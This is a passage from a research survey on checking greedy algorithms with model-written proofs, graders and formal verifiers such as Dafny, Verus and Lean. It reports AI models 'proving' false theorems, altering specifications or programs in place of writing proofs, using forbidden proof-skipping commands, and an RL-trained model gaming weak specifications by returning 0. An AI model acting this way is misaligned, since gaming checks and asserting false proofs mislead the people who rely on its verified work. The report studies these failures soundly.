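If a model has chosen a wrong greedy rule, asking it to prove the rule correct means asking it to prove something false. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested how models respond to such requests, using false versions of theorems from mathematics competitions. Models were more likely to "prove" a false statement when they struggled with the original problem. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the strongest model in that test "proved" false statements about 29% of the time. Several remedies reduced the rate, but none eliminated it.

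A safer prompt would ask for a proof or a counterexample and let the model say that it has found neither. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scoring scheme that gives a model two points for saying outright that a false statement is false or that it can't prove the statement as written, and one point if it says neither but doesn't fully go along with the statement. The prompt used for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of model-written proofs, told models that expressing uncertainty was much better than making incorrect statements.

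### Models as graders of proofs

A second model can check the first one's proof, but it may accept the same mistake. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems, some about algorithms. Seven models graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed best with the experts overall, but it still passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of them.

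The graders were especially lenient in combinatorics. In algorithms, some were slightly stricter than the experts, so the overall rates don't necessarily apply to proofs of greedy rules.

One problem was to prove an "if and only if" statement about when a network has a unique minimum spanning tree, but one direction of the statement was false. Some models gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3, as grader, marked one counterexample as valid but gave the answer only 0.75 out of 1 because it had not proved the statement. A grader like this would penalize a model for showing that its greedy rule was wrong.

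Graders have probably improved since then. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested proofs of results from leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and its AI verifier agreed with expert verdicts more than 90% of the time. That figure covers both correct and incorrect proofs, so it doesn't show how often the verifier accepts an incorrect one.

### How much an informal proof should count

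A proof can be useful evidence even if the grader is unreliable, because checking it can catch errors that small tests cannot. In an earlier example, 44 of 100 programs passed the samples, of which 30 were correct and 14 used a greedy rule that no small sample could expose. If each of the 44 came with a proof, and a grader accepted 90% of the proofs for correct programs and 38% of those for wrong ones, about 27 correct programs and five wrong ones would remain. The share of wrong programs would fall from 32% to about 16%.

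The benefit depends on how often a wrong rule comes with a convincing proof. If the grader accepted 90% of the proofs for both correct and incorrect programs, the share of incorrect programs would stay at 32%. This could happen if the model that wrote the proof also graded it and made the same mistake about the rule.

A program can also test individual steps of a proof. Jha and Jha propose studying whether models can run code to check exchange arguments before submitting a solution. For the knapsack problem, a brute-force program could list every optimal load for many small inputs, perform the proposed swap on each, and check the new weight and value.

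This check can reveal a false step in the proof even when the greedy answer is right. Suppose B and C are worth $6 each instead of $9. The greedy rule takes A for $12, and B and C together are also worth $12, so comparing the answers reveals no error. But replacing B with A in the load of B and C still gives 11 pounds, which is over the limit, so the proof fails the check.

Such checks can refute an exchange argument, but passing them on small inputs doesn't prove that the swap is always legal. For stronger assurance, *Theorist Toolbox* recommends a proof assistant, software that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

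## Machine-checked proofs of contest programs, 2025 to 2026

Software can check a proof about a program only if someone first states exactly what the program must do. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into three parts. The specification states which inputs the program must handle and what its output must satisfy. The code computes the output. The proof shows that the code meets the specification on every allowed input, not just on the inputs in a test suite.

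### A specification for the coin problem

Suppose a program receives an amount N and returns three numbers, a, b and c, which tell the cashier how many coins of 1, 10 and 25 to hand over. All four are whole numbers, and none is negative. The specification places two conditions on the output:

- The coins add up to N: a + 10b + 25c = N.
- No other combination that adds up to N uses fewer coins: for all whole numbers x, y, z ≥ 0, if x + 10y + 25z = N, then a + b + c ≤ x + y + z.

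"Largest coin first" always meets the first condition but can fail the second. For N = 30, it returns a = 5, b = 0 and c = 1, a total of six coins. Three coins also make 30 (x = 0, y = 3, z = 0), so the second condition requires 6 ≤ 3, which is false. The program therefore does not meet its specification, and there is no valid proof that it does, however many tests it passes.

A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a program is wrong, because the program may be correct and the prover too weak. Proving the negation of the correctness claim does show that the program is wrong, and paying 30 with three 10s is such a proof here. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that tries to prove either a statement or its negation. For a wrong greedy rule, proving the negation usually means finding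 a counterexample, which is also what CodeHacker's attackers have to do.

### Loop invariants and the exchange argument

A shorter version of the coin program only counts the coins:

```
rest = N
count = 0
while rest > 0:
    c = the largest coin that is at most rest
    rest = rest - c
    count = count + 1
```

The loop may run any number of times, so a proof can't go through the passes one by one. It uses a loop invariant instead, a statement that holds before the first pass and still holds after every pass. Let M(x) again be the smallest number of coins that can pay x. A suitable invariant is

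count + M(rest) = M(N).

In words, the program can still finish with the smallest possible number of coins. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, count is 0 and rest is N, so the invariant holds.
2. Each pass adds 1 to count and subtracts c from rest. The invariant survives if M(rest) = 1 + M(rest − c).
3. When the loop ends, rest is 0. Since M(0) = 0, count equals M(N), which is what the specification requires.

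The proof must also show that the loop ends, which it does because rest gets smaller on every pass.

The equation in step 2 is the greedy-choice property, which says that some optimal payment of the remaining amount contains the coin c. The formal proof establishes it with an exchange argument, usually as a separate lemma. For coins of 1, 5 and 25, suppose the remaining amount is at least 25 and an optimal payment contains no 25. It has at most four 1s, because a 5 could replace five of them, so the 5s must cover at least 21. There are then at least five 5s, and a single 25 could replace five of them, which contradicts the assumption that the payment was optimal. Every optimal payment therefore contains a 25. For amounts from 5 to 24, the same argument shows that an optimal payment contains a 5.

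With coins of 1, 10 and 25, the lemma is false and the invariant does not hold. For N = 30, count + M(rest) is 0 + 3 = 3 before the first pass and 1 + 5 = 6 after it. Steps 1 and 3 are still valid, so the proof fails only at the step that depends on the greedy choice being optimal.

Three tools for checking such proofs appear in most of the research. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. In both, a person or a model writes the invariants and lemmas, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the remaining logic. Lean is a proof assistant that requires more explicit steps and checks them all with a small program called its kernel. Zhao and colleagues point out that the solvers are much larger than the kernel and have a history of bugs, so Lean offers stronger assurance but takes more work.

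A proof in Verus also has to show that no calculation overflows, so verification would reject the lecture-hall program whose fees add up to more than a 32-bit integer can hold, as well as one with a wrong rule. But the coin specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tried every possible payment would satisfy it too.

### The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For most tasks, they gave each of nine models five attempts, with the verifier's error messages after each failure.

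AlgoVeri followed in February 2026 with 77 textbook algorithms, each specified equivalently in all three languages. The models tested on it could revise their work up to 15 times, except GPT-5.3 Codex, which was limited to eight.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vericoding, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Vericoding, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
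| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The AlgoVeri scores are lower partly because its algorithms are harder and partly because some vericoding specifications require very little. One vericoding task is to find the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest sequence of increasing numbers that can be left after deleting entries. The Dafny and Verus specifications required only that the answer lie between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returned 0 would meet them, as Zhao and colleagues observe.

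The weak specification would also accept a wrong greedy rule, such as keeping the first number and then every number larger than the last one kept. For the list 9, 1, 2, 3, this rule keeps only the 9 and gives the answer 1, although the increasing subsequence 1, 2, 3 has length 3. AlgoVeri's version has the same form as the coin specification. It requires that some increasing subsequence has the reported length and that none is longer.

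Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated from a different language.

A verifier may also accept a correct program that isn't the one the task asked for. In Dafny, 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's AlgoVeri solutions passed the verifier, but only 40% also passed a second check by a language model. The solutions that passed only the verifier either used a forbidden command that makes the verifier assume something without proof, or implemented a simpler algorithm than the one in the task.

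AlgoVeri's scores are already out of date. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver, running on an Anthropic model, had resolved all 77 tasks in Lean, proving or refuting each one. EasyProver could change only the proofs, not the statements, whereas AlgoVeri's own evaluation also required models to write the programs.

### How VeriContest checked its specifications

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of contest-style problems. It first appeared in May 2026, and the revised version used here has 1,006 problems, 722 from the practice site LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. Each problem has a specification, a Rust program that the site's judge accepted, and a Verus proof that the program meets the specification.

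Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 specifications, programs and proofs by hand. A coding agent then produced the rest, and at least two experts reviewed each one. If the agent could not complete a proof in 20 minutes, an expert helped or took over. The team dropped any problem that was still unproved after another 20 minutes.

The team dropped 354 of the 1,360 problems it attempted for this reason. The most common obstacle was proving that a greedy or dynamic programming method is optimal, which accounted for 159 of the 354 (45%). This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that optimality proofs are unusually hard to write formally, though the count doesn't separate greedy algorithms from dynamic programming. VeriContest therefore leaves out many of the greedy problems whose proofs are hardest.

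A specification can be so strict that it rejects correct programs, or so weak that it accepts incorrect ones. The Verus proofs give some protection against excessive strictness, because each specification accepts at least one program that a judge also accepted. They also give some protection against the judge's own errors, because the team could have proved a wrongly accepted program with an unsound greedy rule correct only if the specification was too weak.

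To find weak specifications, Xie and colleagues collected wrong outputs and checked whether each specification rejected them. A language model wrote five subtly wrong versions of each program, and the team kept those that passed some but not all tests. Another tool made small changes to the code, such as swapping one operator for another, and a script altered correct outputs directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs.

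The source of a wrong output matters for greedy problems. Suppose the coin specification required only that the coins add up to N and omitted its second condition, optimality. It would still reject most randomly altered outputs, such as five 1s and two 25s when N is 30, because they have the wrong total. But it would accept five 1s and one 25, the output of "largest coin first". Legal but suboptimal outputs like this one reveal that the optimality condition is missing.

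The researchers' tool, Post2Exe, could turn 854 of the 1,006 output conditions into programs and run them on the wrong outputs. It exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the program should return −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification had conditions for −1 and for positions from 0 upward, but none for other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8.

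Human review found other errors. One specification constrained the program's answer only when the program gave one, so a program that returned nothing would satisfy it even when a solution existed. In total, the team corrected 132 specifications, 13% of the benchmark. This is a high rate for work by an agent and experts in formal methods, and Xie and colleagues say that some errors may remain.

### GPT-5.5's scores on VeriContest

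Xie and colleagues tested ten models on each part separately and then on all parts together, with one attempt per problem. For the code column below, models received the ordinary problem statement, and their programs had to pass every test. For the proof column, models received the correct specification and program and had to write only the proof. For the last column, they received the problem statement and had to write the specification, program and proof.

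| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 17.30% | 13.52% | 3.48% |

In an earlier version of the paper, which used 946 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 92.18% on code, 48.31% on specifications, 13.95% on proofs and 5.29% on all three.

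For almost every problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed the tests, but it produced a complete verified solution for only 68 of the 1,006 problems. Its other programs weren't necessarily wrong, since many of the failures came from Verus's unfamiliar syntax. In 36% of its failed proof attempts, it changed the specification or the program instead of only adding a proof.

Syntax errors also account for 72% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications. The paper's breakdown of errors implies that, among the specifications Verus could parse, about 5% of GPT-5.5's and about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's had wrong output conditions. Wrong output conditions are more dangerous than syntax errors because Verus doesn't report them.

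In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program for the sorted-list problem and a valid proof, but its specification required only that the output contain two numbers. Verus accepted the result, though a program that always returned 0 and 0 would also have met the specification.

A single attempt is also a harsh test of proof writing, because people and agents normally revise a proof using the verifier's error messages. On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% with one attempt, 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair based on the error messages.

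### Proving every VeriContest program

In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the VeriContest benchmark correct. They work at Asymptotic, which makes Rust-Prover, the verifier used in the study. They used a September copy of VeriContest with 1,007 problems, including 61 that the original evaluation had left out.

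Rust-Prover first restates each Verus specification as a small Rust function that calls the program and checks its output. An automatic translator did this for 768 problems, and agents did it for the other 239. Other tools then translate the program and the specification into Lean, where each specification function becomes a theorem that the function returns normally on every allowed input. The function would return an error if the program overflowed or gave a wrong output, so a proof rules out both. Some problems need several specification functions, so the 1,007 problems produced 1,325 theorems.

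A fixed sequence of automatic proof steps tries each theorem first, and an agent then proves whatever remains. The agent has three hours and up to 40 official checks per theorem, and it can run Lean on its own drafts without limit.

Serbanuta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reverses the digits of an integer. Opus 5.5 found the invariant that finishing the reversal from the current state gives the expected answer. It has the same form as the coin invariant, under which finishing optimally from the current state gives the optimal total. The proof took three official checks and about two minutes, and added about 150 lines of Lean.

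The acceptance check prevents the shortcuts seen in earlier benchmarks. The theorem and the translated program must match the pipeline's output byte for byte, so an agent can't make its task easier by changing them. Lean must also report that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, which rules out commands that skip a proof. Serbanuta and colleagues then rechecked every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project.

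The run took about 35 hours with three agents working in parallel and cost $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and no theorem needed more than seven checks.

The company was testing its own product, but the proofs are trustworthy because Lean's kernel checked them. The translation requires more trust, because a proof about a wrongly translated program or specification is little evidence that the original program is correct. The team ran 658 of the restated specifications on VeriContest's correct and wrong outputs, and all of them accepted the correct outputs and rejected the wrong ones. Agents reviewed another 171 individually and a sample of 40 from the remaining 178, and found no errors in the sample. The team also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original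 program's.

### Cheaper models and the original Verus task

Serbanuta and colleagues repeated ten of the theorems with nine models, at five settings for how much reasoning the model does before answering. The table shows results for the lowest and highest settings.

| Model | Proved, lowest setting | Proved, highest setting | Cost per proof, highest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $7.97 |
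| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.22 |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the models, but other runs confirm that cheap models can prove most of the theorems. Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest setting proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost, which omits some of Luna's sessions, was $643, about a third of the original run's.

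The improvement over GPT-5.5's 13.82% doesn't depend on switching from Verus to Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some in training, but no Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems existed before the company's run.

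### True theorems and false ones

In both experiments, the model received a correct program and an expert-reviewed specification, so it didn't have to choose an algorithm or interpret the problem statement. The results show that proving a correct program correct has become easy, at least for problems of this kind, but not that models write the right specifications or notice when a greedy rule is wrong.

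The theorems were also known to be provable, because VeriContest includes only programs with a finished Verus proof. The 159 greedy and dynamic programming problems that Xie and colleagues dropped would be a harder test. Opus 5.5 could probably prove many of them, given how much it improved on earlier models, but Serbanuta and colleagues' run didn't include them.

Their run also contained no false theorems, although an agent could return a theorem it believed to be false and explain why. Given "largest coin first" and the correct coin specification, an agent would have to recognize that the theorem was false and find a counterexample, such as the amount 30. The run doesn't show how often an agent would do this, or how long it would first try to prove the theorem.

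Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver on theorems that nobody had already proved. They had models write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated the programs into Lean, and had another model write statements about the programs. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. It proved 67% of the statements about easy problems and 38% about hard ones.

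EasyProver left nearly all the others neither proved nor refuted. These statements may be true but need more time to prove, or false with a counterexample that the system didn't find. A contest judge that required proofs could neither accept the corresponding programs nor reject them as wrong.

EasyProver can refute some false statements. On a separate set of 600 verification tasks from industry, it proved 588, refuted nine and left three unresolved. None of these studies gives success rates for greedy programs alone, whether correct or incorrect.

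The 6.76% score for complete solutions is probably out of date as well. GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model, had only one attempt, and the later results show how much newer models and repeated checking help with proofs. But Serbanuta and colleagues tested only the proof stage, so their results don't include a new score for the whole task.

### Faulty specifications

The case for requiring proofs is that they cover inputs no tester thought of. For example, a counterexample to "fewest conflicts first" needs at least nine intervals, but an attempt to prove the rule correct would fail at the exchange argument even if nobody had found one. Bursuc and colleagues illustrate the general point with the Shellshock vulnerability, which remained in a standard Unix component for 25 years despite extensive testing.

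The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection to them, one that Forišek raised in 2006. Proofs are still longer than programs (the median in VeriContest is 94 lines for proofs and 33 for code), but a model can now write a proof for about a dollar.

A stronger objection is that a faulty specification only moves the error from the code to the specification. A program that pays every amount in 1s meets the first coin condition, and a verifier would accept it if the second condition were missing. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that as verification gets easier, people should shift effort from checking code to checking specifications.

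A model can learn to exploit gaps in a specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write Dafny programs, giving it the full reward of 1 whenever the verifier accepted a program. The average reward on problems outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But Tan read some of the programs and found that many did not solve the intended problem. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program returned 0.

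Another specification included a function that computed the right answer, and the model called it. Such a function can also be wrong. If the coin specification defined the right number of coins as the number "largest coin first" produces, a verifier would accept that rule for every amount, including 30. A specification for an optimization problem should compare the output with all feasible solutions, as the second coin condition does.

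Tan then used a language model to remove tasks with unfaithful, trivial or overly revealing specifications, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks. On these, the average reward outside the training set never exceeded 0.247. The remaining tasks were also harder, so weak specifications don't account for the whole difference.

Moving the error into the specification still has advantages for greedy problems, because the condition that no feasible answer is better doesn't depend on the rule the program uses. A reviewer can check it without knowing whether the program takes the shortest interval first or the one with the fewest conflicts. But specifications aren't always much shorter than programs. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33.

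Misreading the problem is harder to catch when one model writes both the program and the specification. In the earlier problem about removing neighbouring numbers from a list, a model that overlooked the rule about neighbours could omit it from both, and the proof would still be valid. Wei and colleagues' error counts suggest that this gap is serious, since R1 misread problems almost as often as it chose the wrong algorithm.

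Sample tests are poor at exposing wrong greedy rules, but they can help check a model's specification. Their expected outputs come from the problem's author and don't depend on the model's reading of the statement, so if the specification rejects one, the model has probably misunderstood something. A specification that is too weak will still accept every sample output, so Xie and colleagues also needed thousands of wrong outputs.
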